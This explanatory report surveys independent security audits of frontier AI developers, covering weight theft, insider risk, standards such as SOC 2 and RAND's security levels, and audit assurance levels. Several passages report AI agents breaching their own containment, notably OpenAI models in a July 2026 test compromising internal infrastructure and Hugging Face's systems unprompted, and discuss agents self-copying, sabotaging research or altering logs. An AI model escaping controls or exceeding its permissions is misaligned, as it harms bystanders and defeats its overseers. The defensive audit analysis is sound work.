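# Independent security audits of frontier AI developers: existing regimes and ways to encourage them

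## What is an independent security audit of a frontier AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. In an independent security audit, an outside body examines how well the company guards its models, systems and data. The auditor applies stated criteria and sees information that the public does not. This access matters because someone with an ordinary customer's account can learn a lot about how a model behaves but almost nothing about who is able to copy it.

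*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than forty authors, defines frontier AI auditing broadly: outsiders verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. According to the proposal, nothing fully met this definition at the end of 2025. Outsiders did carry out tests, but mostly of models rather than the companies behind them, and most testers had the same access as any user.

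### What a developer has to protect, and from whom

The asset that gets the most attention is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why they are worth stealing. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from them. Two things help the defender. Weights run to terabytes, so it is easier to notice someone copying them out, and most people who use them never need to read the file itself.

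Training code and know-how are harder to secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and that a conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal it. It is valuable because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Whoever steals the methods gets that saving without doing the research.

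Then there is user data: conversations, uploaded files, billing details, and the digital keys that connect a customer's software to the model.

The newest item is the developer's own AI agents, which are models that run code and use tools inside the company's systems, sometimes with wide permissions. In July 2026 OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity test, got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Agents are hard to secure because the developer has to stop outsiders from hijacking them and also stop the agents themselves from breaching systems.

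RAND sorts human attackers into five classes by resources, with the best-funded state operations at the top, and lists 38 ways they might get at the weights. Many of these, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee or having an accomplice apply for a job, involve no hacking in the usual sense. RAND's 32 interviewees disagreed about what states can do but largely agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

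Insiders can include people whom the developer does not employ directly. In April 2026 a worker at an Anthropic contractor reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, and shared that access with colleagues. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which it had learned from data hackers stole from Mercor, a recruitment company that handled data for AI developers. The hackers had reached Mercor through a compromised piece of open-source software. The article describes people using the model, not stealing its weights. An auditor who examined only Anthropic's own servers would have missed most of the route the group took.

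### Security and safety

Security means protecting the AI system, and the infrastructure, intellectual property and user data around it, from unauthorised access, theft, manipulation or disruption. Safety means that the system works without causing significant harm, whether through accident or misuse. Brundage and colleagues distinguish the two in roughly these terms. A system can have one without the other. For example, a company might guard a model well even though it gives customers dangerous advice, or leave a harmless model on an unprotected server.

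The theft of a model's weights shows why auditors often assess safety and security together. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. While the model runs on the developer's computers, filters screen questions and answers, staff watch for suspicious use and close accounts, and the model has been trained to refuse. If someone steals the weights and runs them on his own machines, the filters and monitoring no longer apply, and he can retrain the model to stop refusing. The safety claim then no longer holds, and no test of the model's behaviour would have predicted the theft. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) also notes that controls on a model's behaviour do not protect its weights from theft.

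In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, a safety problem with the models' behaviour led to a security breach at two companies.

But not every outside review covers both. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to models, source code and internal staff. The assignments listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concern whether models act as intended and whether monitoring would catch them if they did not. That work is relevant to containing agents, but it would not show a customer whether a bribed engineer could steal the weights.

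### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification and accreditation

People use these words loosely, developers' press offices included. One claim is enough to separate them: "no single employee can copy the weights."

| Term | Meaning | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test or assessment of a model, system or practice | A tester takes an ordinary engineer's account and tries to copy the weights |
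| Verification | A check on whether a specific claim is true | A checker finds every copy of the weights, lists who can read each one, and confirms that every route needs a second person |
| Audit | A systematic examination of claims and practices against stated criteria | An auditor verifies the claim, then examines whether staff follow the rule day to day and whether the rule is strict enough |
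| Certification | A formal statement by an outside body that an organisation meets a named standard | A certifier confirms that the company meets the standard, which may or may not contain such a rule |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent | An accreditation body examines the auditor and never looks at the weights |

Verifying a security claim requires much more than evaluating a developer's defenses. If a tester tries and fails to copy the weights, the test shows only that one account did not allow it on one day. There may still be a forgotten backup with looser controls, and RAND lists less secure extra copies among the routes attackers could use. To verify that something does not exist or cannot happen, a checker has to know that they have seen everything. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem.

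A pilot review at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 left a similar gap. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, found several vulnerabilities in the company's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups had not verified the fixes. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for them.

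Verification also needs a claim precise enough to be true or false. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to make theft of its weights "extremely difficult for non-state actors", and later for states as well. The review gave that developer 0% for quantitative thresholds on containment because the developer had set none. Without a threshold, checkers could disagree about whether theft is "extremely difficult". "No single employee can copy the weights" is a better claim because one counterexample would disprove it.

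Even so, a true claim may promise too little security. Two employees can collude, and an attacker can steal two passwords. An audit therefore goes beyond verifying that a claim is true and also assesses whether the security it describes is good enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to measure developers against outside standards as well as their own promises, because otherwise a company could pass by promising very little.

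Certificates are the form of assurance a buyer is most likely to see. Gomez and colleagues note that developers already hold general security credentials, such as ISO and SOC 2, and display them on their websites. What a credential shows about the security of the model weights depends on what its standard requires. Accreditation for auditors of frontier AI was still a proposal in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues recommended setting up a programme.

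### Internal audit, a customer's inspection and an independent audit

Most large companies already have internal auditors, who check the organisation's governance, risk management and controls. They report directly to the board so that the managers under review do not receive the findings first and decide what to do with them. Gomez and colleagues argue that frontier developers should consider internal audit, partly because internal auditors can see more, and more often, than outside auditors can. A company may hire an outside firm to do its internal audit, but the audit is still not independent in the sense used here, because the firm works for the board and has no duty to the public.

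A customer with enough leverage can inspect its supplier directly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, cites the US Department of Defense, which stations staff inside weapons contractors' plants to oversee work as it happens. But this arrangement serves only one buyer. The inspectors look at what their employer is paying for, and a hospital or small bank that buys from the same supplier has neither the leverage to demand an inspection nor any right to the results.

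An independent audit produces a conclusion that people who are not party to the contract can use. Independence is a matter of degree and depends on who picks the auditor, who pays, and who edits the findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, cites a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. It also cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its dealings, and that reviewers it had previously worked with control their own conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said that it did not want the right to approve the full text and that its standard practice was to redact confidential material.

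### Why outsiders want audits

If two developers promise strong security but only one pays for it, a hospital choosing between them cannot tell which promise is real. It therefore has no reason to pay extra for the secure developer's product, and that developer gets no return on its security spending while its competitor can charge less. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues expect it in frontier AI unless someone makes security visible to buyers.

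The hospital can use a model every day for a year without learning whether someone has copied the weights. The developer may not know either. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

Developers describe their defences, sometimes at length. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now contains models during research. It runs them in restricted environments inside virtual machines, cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, and has its strongest models try to break out. This is more than many companies would disclose, but a reader still cannot check whether any of it is in place.

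The other economic argument is that a developer does not bear the full cost of a theft, which would be true even if buyers could see everything about its security. Economists call the part of the cost that falls on others an externality. In a hypothetical case, a theft of model weights would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and everyone else $9 billion in cyberattacks and other harm. A new control would cost $50 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. It would save the developer $20 million a year in expected losses, so the developer would lose money by buying it. But it would save society as a whole $200 million a year, four times its price.

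Nobody knows the real figures, but bystanders are harmed, as Hugging Face was. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals took customers' account data and access keys from Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company that is not itself a frontier developer. Notion, which makes workplace software, then had to tell some of its own customers, many of whom had probably never heard of Fireworks, that the breaches had affected them.

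An audit helps buyers more directly than it helps bystanders. It can show the hospital which developer spends the money on security, but it does not make the developer pay for the other $9 billion. A buyer who sees weak security may not mind if the victims will be strangers. To correct the externality, someone has to attach consequences to the audit's result, through a legal duty, a purchasing rule, liability or an insurance premium.

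An independent auditor can examine security details that a developer can't safely publish, such as where the copies of the weights are stored, which accounts can reach them, and which weaknesses remain open. These details would convince an expert, but they would also help a thief, so the auditor reads them in private and publishes only a conclusion. Outsiders must therefore trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues treat public disclosure as a useful baseline for auditing, not as a substitute for it.

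### The case against

Audits require money and staff time, and deeper audits require more. Gomez and colleagues add that frequent reviews slow both development and safety teams. Brundage and colleagues concede that if only some developers submit to audits, the responsible ones take on a burden that their rivals avoid.

Security specialists worry that every auditor is one more person who could leak secrets. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes using access the organisation has approved and going through vendors who hold its information. Developers fear rivals as well as spies. According to Reuters, they have discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. These risks are a reason to control auditors' access tightly. METR and Redwood accepted such controls, working under escort on OpenAI devices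 that never left the premises. The risks are a weaker reason to forgo audits, since companies already show comparable secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired hackers.

False reassurance is harder to answer. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors while they were committing fraud. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, that there is no fraud, and the narrower job the auditor took on. The gap could easily be wider for AI security audits. RAND points out that American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security, so even an honest and competent audit cannot guarantee that nobody will get in. Krywko also warns, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), that AI systems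 are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A hospital that would have kept its patient records away from an unaudited developer might give them to an audited one whose systems changed the week after the audit. Whether the audit has then done more harm than good depends on how deep it went and on whether the auditor told the hospital plainly what it did not cover.

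## What does a security audit check, and against which standards?

The evidence an auditor asks for depends on which attackers the developer needs to keep out. Strong passwords and a locked server room will stop an unskilled attacker, but not an intelligence service that has recruited one of the developer's employees. Many security standards let the company choose which attacker it prepares for, so two developers can meet the same standard and be ready for very different attackers.

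### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study on securing model weights defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each of five classes of attacker. It lists the minimum measures a system would need at each level, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic security training |
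| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
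| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, so a developer could meet every SL2 measure without having any defense against a disgruntled engineer. RAND nevertheless calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

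In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose named contributors include security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

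An auditor can't treat the levels as a checklist. RAND offers its measures as guidance for security teams and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Other specialists might therefore reject an auditor's judgement that a developer has reached SL4.

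Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, since the attacker chooses the route. A developer with SL4 software in an SL2 data centre has, in practice, an SL2 system. The levels measure only protection against theft of the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate five-step scale for protecting know-how, with 44 routes of attack. Other criteria are needed to assess protection against sabotage of a training run or an escape by the developer's own AI agents.

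### Where developers say they stand

Anthropic describes its security in its own terms. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, an internal standard already set out in its safety policy, which covers both misuse of its models and theft of their weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents this as a precaution taken before any model clearly required it. Anthropic (2026) says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals last revised in October 2026, that it hopes and expects its weights to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

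"Most attackers" could mean SL2, SL3 or something in between. Most people who try to break into a company are not spies, so the phrase could be true of a system that any serious intelligence service could steal from. An auditor would have to ask Anthropic which attackers it means before checking anything.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry. According to thezvi's blog commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these name RAND's SL4 and call for protection against insiders, up to and including the chief executive. The commentary objects that the policy does not seem to hold Anthropic itself to these recommendations.

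The roadmap contains dated goals. By July 2027, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Anthropic also notes that security depends on the weakest link, so the unfinished improvements deserve the most attention. It redacts parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but an auditor with access to the full version could check whether anything critical had been delayed.

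Anthropic's work on isolated networks, which SL5 requires, is at an early stage. In May 2026 the company doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that by October the company had built prototype environments to learn how much isolation would reduce productivity, but had not given physical security the same attention. The company planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

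### What the auditor asks to see

A written policy shows only what management wants, so an auditor also needs records of what staff did and, where possible, a test of what the system does when somebody breaks the rules. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists in-person inspections, incident reports, whistleblowers and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) among the ways to check compliance.

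For the weights, the auditor starts with a list of every copy, including backups, and every person and program that can read each one. To catch forgotten copies, the auditor would compare the company's own list with storage records and network logs and look for unexplained files about the size of the weights. RAND's interviewees disagreed about how many people should have access. Some said the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

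The SL4 limit on outgoing data is easier to test. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. Over a connection that carries ten gigabytes a second, a thief could copy them in a little over three minutes. If hardware limits the connection to one megabyte a second, the same theft takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The auditor would ask for the setting, check that nobody can change it remotely, and try to exceed it. They would also count the machines that can send data out, because ten with the same limit could together send out the weights in less than two and a half days. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and disruptive.

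#### Insiders

An auditor can learn a lot about insider risk from routine records. If an engineer left on 3 March and her account was still active on 20 March, the company's rule about closing accounts is not working. When an action needs approval from two people, logs showing that the second approval always arrives within five seconds suggest that the second person isn't reading the request. The auditor would also ask how the company screens people before giving them access, and whether it screens them again later.

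An auditor can confirm that a company ran background checks on its staff, but a well-prepared foreign agent would pass many of them. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff, with deeper checks and closer monitoring for those nearest the model weights. They call this the best approximation of government clearance that a private company can manage, but leave open whether it is enough to protect against a state.

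#### Training infrastructure

An attacker may try to sabotage a model rather than steal it, for instance by adding training data that makes it misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase. To check the protections against this, the auditor needs a record of each change to the training code and data and who made it, and proof that the machines run only approved code. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes frequent comparisons between a running system and a trusted reference copy, and the auditor could repeat one of these comparisons without warning.

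Outside data is harder to check. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, notes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to record where public training data came from and how they used it. This record lets investigators trace a problem afterwards but doesn't prevent one. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to quarantine outside data for automated and human review, though they concede that current detection methods would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

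After training, someone could still swap or alter the model. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began attaching digital signatures to its internal model traffic, which have detected one rare, harmless fault. An auditor could ask to substitute a slightly altered model and test whether the system detects it.

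#### Suppliers and sites

A supplier list should record what each supplier can reach and what it knows. The April 2026 access to Claude Mythos, for example, began with a breach at a recruitment company. The auditor would want the contracts, evidence that somebody checked each important supplier's security, and a list of active contractor accounts. At SL3, RAND expects suppliers' security to match the developer's own, but a developer can seldom get a chipmaker to meet that standard. According to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial AI chips still fall short of SL5 requirements, their makers' threat models exclude physical attacks, and new hardware protections take years to develop. The auditor may therefore have to record a weakness that the developer cannot fix this year.

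Auditors need to visit physical sites, because a review of documents would not find a malicious device plugged into the back of a server. RAND mentions a USB cable, on sale for $180, that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Auditors can also check visitor logs, badge records and the results of device searches, and send someone to try to walk in without authorisation. When a cloud company owns the building, auditors also need either the right to inspect the company's premises or a report from someone who has inspected them. Anthropic added data centre security to its roadmap in October 2026 because it is building more of its own sites.

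#### Monitoring and incident response

Companies can produce extensive logs that nobody reads. An auditor can test monitoring by planting a worthless file the size of the model weights, starting to copy it out, and timing how long it takes for someone to intervene. The auditor should also check whether administrators could delete evidence of their own actions. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes hardware protection for logs to prevent this.

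For incident response, the auditor would ask for the written plan, the results of the last rehearsal and a timeline of every recent incident showing when it began, when it was noticed and contained, and whom the company told. Comparing this timeline with internal messages may show incidents that staff discussed but never recorded. ETSI requires developers to create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans. Recovery helps less with stolen weights than with most other losses, because the developer can restore its systems but cannot make the weights secret again. The time between the start of an intrusion and its detection therefore matters more than the time taken to restore service.

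#### The developer's own agents

Existing standards are least useful to an auditor when the system being audited is an agent. Thiergart and colleagues classify models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves to outside systems as a distinct insider threat. They expect defences against state attackers to help with much of the problem, but their first draft contains no measures specific to such models. ETSI requires developers to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risk of those permissions. This rule is sensible for any software, but it does not address what happens when an agent looks for a way around its permissions, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

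An auditor would have to assemble the criteria from several places. They would ask for a list of the agents running inside the company, with the passwords and digital keys each one can use, and would trace every connection from the agents' environment to the rest of the network and the internet. They would want the results of all attempts to break out, including those that succeeded, and a record of the repairs that followed. They would also check which model the developer tested, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an experiment with reduced safeguards, and a test of the public version would have examined the wrong system. The auditor also needs to know who can shut the agents down outside working hours, and whether the agents can alter the logs that record what they do.

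By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. An auditor would then need to examine that AI, because it would have broad access to sensitive records and might miss suspicious behaviour.

### The standards an auditor can use

No established standard covers this whole list. The best-known standards were not written with model weight theft in mind, and the newer AI standards are either broad or unfinished.

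| Standard | Author | What an outsider attests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | American Institute of Certified Public Accountants | An accounting firm gives an opinion on the company's controls over a described system | The company draws the boundary and designs the controls; no attacker specified |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | A certifier confirms that the company runs a security management system that meets the standard | How much risk the company may accept |
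| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | A certifier confirms that the company has a system for managing AI responsibly | Detailed protection of weights |
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | NIST, the American standards agency | Nothing by default; NIST issues no certificate | The company sets its own target |
| AI control overlays | NIST | Nothing yet | Unfinished in January 2026 |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI, a European standards body | An assessor can check an AI system against its provisions | What counts as "proportionate" protection for weights |

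SOC 2 is an accountant's report rather than a certificate. The company describes a system and the controls that protect it, and the accountants assess these against published criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Type 2 is much better evidence, because a Type 1 report can cover well-designed controls that the company introduced only the day before.

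ISO/IEC 27001 covers how a company manages security. The company must identify its risks, decide how to handle them, assign responsibility and keep improving. It must also justify leaving out any control in the standard's catalogue. A certifier may reject a careless risk assessment, but a company that considers an attack by a foreign state and formally accepts the risk can still comply. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI and covers matters such as effects on people, data quality and human oversight. It focuses more on whether a company considers the consequences of its AI than on protecting the AI from theft.

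NIST's Cybersecurity Framework gives companies a common vocabulary for governing, preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks. RAND observes that general frameworks like this have moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. This suits a company whose failures mainly hurt itself. But without a shared idea of the attacker, companies can reach what RAND calls "wildly different conceptions" of robust security, which is a problem when their failures harm others.

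NIST is developing more specific guidance through overlays on SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced plans for overlays covering generative and predictive AI, single and multiple agents, and AI developers. By January 2026, NIST had an annotated outline covering the general method and predictive AI, and it invited comments until mid-February before writing a first public draft (NIST, 2026). At that point the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), listed no finished overlay. The outline did not cover the overlays for agents and developers, which would be the most useful for a frontier audit. Thiergart and colleagues built their SL5 draft as an overlay on the same catalogue. It is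 far more demanding about protecting model weights, but it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and leaves many ordinary controls for later versions.

ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025, and European national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard. It sets out 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of old models, and a companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess a system against them. The standard covers data poisoning and attacks through a model's public interface, which older standards largely omit. It requires only "proportionate protections" for confidential weights. A developer could argue that encryption and good passwords are proportionate, and the text would give an auditor little basis for deciding whether they are. The standard recommends but does not require independent security testers.

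The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, also contain security requirements. For now, an auditor assessing whether a developer's weights are secure against state attackers would probably have to combine SP 800-53 with RAND's benchmarks and explain every choice.

### Which certificates developers hold

OpenAI advertised SOC 2 compliance when it launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Developers can use these credentials to answer questions that corporate customers commonly ask, such as whether the supplier controls access to their data and has somebody responsible for its AI policies.

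The scope of such a credential matters more than its name. A SOC 2 report on a chat product may cover the servers that store customers' conversations but not the research cluster where engineers train the next model. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one component and draw conclusions about the whole organisation. A buyer makes this error by reading "SOC 2" on a website and assuming it covers the model weights.

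### A clean SOC 2 report against a state intelligence service

A hypothetical developer has a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering January to June. The opinion is clean, meaning the accountants found no failure serious enough to qualify it. A foreign intelligence service wants the weights of the developer's best model. A hospital that buys from the developer has read the report and wants to know whether it should worry.

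The hospital should first check which systems the system description covers. If it covers only the customer-facing service and its data, the report provides no evidence about the security of the research cluster, and an attacker could steal the weights from there even if everything in the report is accurate.

Suppose the description does include the research cluster. One control requires a manager to approve each new grant of access to the weights. The accountants checked a random sample of 25 of the period's 400 grants and found an approval for each. This is evidence that managers usually follow the rule. But the intelligence service needs only one unapproved grant to reach the weights, and if eight of the 400 had no approval, a sample of 25 would miss all eight about 59% of the time.

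An attacker may be able to steal a model's weights even if every control in the developer's SOC 2 report works as described. For example, it could bribe an engineer whose access a manager properly approved and who logs in with her own password and security key. Whether she can then copy the weights depends on whether a second person must approve the transfer and whether hardware limits how much data can leave. SOC 2 does not prescribe either measure, so if the company did not list them among its controls, the accountants had no reason to test them.

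The service could also break in through a software flaw that nobody else has discovered. The report may show that the developer installs security updates within a week of their release, but no update exists for a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. RAND expects attackers at SL4 to know of many such flaws, which is one reason it calls for four independent layers of security at that level.

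The accountants may have tested detection by confirming that analysts reviewed each alert, but that does not show that a careful intruder would trigger one. A theft in September would also fall outside the period the report covers.

The hospital can still conclude from a clean Type 2 report that the developer probably has the described system's routine security in order, which will help keep out the amateurs and opportunists of SL1 and SL2. But it should not treat the report as evidence about SL4. To judge that, it would need to know whether an outside team with experience of intelligence agencies had tried to steal the weights, with access to the system's design and code and enough time and money to do it properly. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes such tests and compliance with FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest baseline for cloud services. If the team failed, the hospital should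 ask which routes it tried, including whether it tried to bribe an engineer.

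## How deep must an audit go before its conclusion can be relied on?

A hospital that reads "the weights are secure" in an audit summary needs to know how the auditor reached that conclusion. The auditor may have asked the head of security, or may have spent a year going through storage records. Accountants distinguish less thorough checks from more thorough ones by calling the assurance they give "limited" or "reasonable". For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

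AALs measure how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whereas RAND's security levels (SLs) measure how good a developer's defences are. So an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer has reached only SL2, while an AAL-1 audit could credit a developer with SL4 based on little more than the developer's own claims.

### The four assurance levels

Much of the difference between the levels is in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor sees only a model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access includes everything, even the weights.

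| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, plus a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, internal documents, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods |
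| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several separate teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

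Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as having "very high uncertainty". They also described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, so meeting the 2027 dates depends on research that may not succeed.

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to get past the safeguards, reads the documents the company provides and interviews a few key people. This can reveal a model that writes working attack code, or a stated policy that the company's own paperwork contradicts. But the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, and will miss a rule that nobody follows, a system that nobody mentioned, or anything the company deliberately hides. For example, if the company claims that no single employee can copy the weights, the auditor may get only a signed statement that this rule exists.

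METR had roughly this kind of access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR 2026). OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and written answers to a questionnaire. Testers cannot learn from this kind of testing who can read the file containing the model's weights.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather directly. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read release checklists and decision records, and ask staff in several departments how decisions really get made. They also use statistical signatures to check that the model under audit is the one customers use. To check the security of the model's weights, they could pull the access records for a sample of storage locations and try to get around the two-person rule. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at this level to start finding careless practices, cherry-picked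 test results and basic failures of security controls. An AAL-2 audit can still miss a copy of the weights stored outside the sampled locations, or a fraud that the company has kept up for years.

At AAL-3, auditors review major decisions as they happen and use automated tools to monitor changes in models and computing use. They can also compare the computing power a company has with the amount its records account for. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 AI chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, but its records account for only 70 million. The missing two million chip-hours are enough to run about 2,800 chips all month. The gap might come from idle chips, bad bookkeeping, or an undisclosed training run whose weights are stored somewhere the auditors didn't examine. This comparison does little to detect theft of model weights, because copying them takes almost no computing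 power.

An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment and corner-cutting, but it depends on working monitoring and at least one honest, competent auditor. Tampered chips or collusion among several people could defeat it.

AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the developer will cheat if it can. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites without warning, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, offer rewards to whistleblowers and attack their own verification tools. The teams should be able to find even fairly small hidden training runs, but they could still miss a trick that the audit's designers did not foresee or an unknown weakness in a trusted cryptographic method. Brundage and colleagues took the idea partly from arms control and suggest such audits might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

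Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-1 is too shallow to support a security claim. A hospital that wants to know whether a developer follows its own security rules could reasonably rely on an AAL-2 audit, provided it trusts the developer not to lie.

State attackers make this harder, because an honest company can be wrong about its own security. An intruder who controls the company's logs can deceive both management and an AAL-2 auditor who samples those logs. Relying on a claim of SL4 or SL5 therefore requires evidence an intruder could not have altered, such as tamper-evident records. Auditors would not routinely have such evidence below AAL-3.

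### Whether anyone has gone beyond AAL-1

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a review rated AAL-2 or AAL-3. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits at his new research institute, which exists mainly to study and encourage auditing.

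Apollo Research's work at OpenAI may come closest. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six is working inside the company for four months. The team can use unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk with researchers. The arrangement resembles AAL-2 in length and access, but the team is studying whether models covertly work against their developer, not how well OpenAI guards the weights.

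thezvi welcomes the agreement but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo itself had warned that month, in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such projects "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore what they find.

### How a correct finding can mislead

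An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens, all of them forms of abstraction error. A buyer makes the same kind of error by reading "SOC 2" and assuming that the audit covered the model weights.

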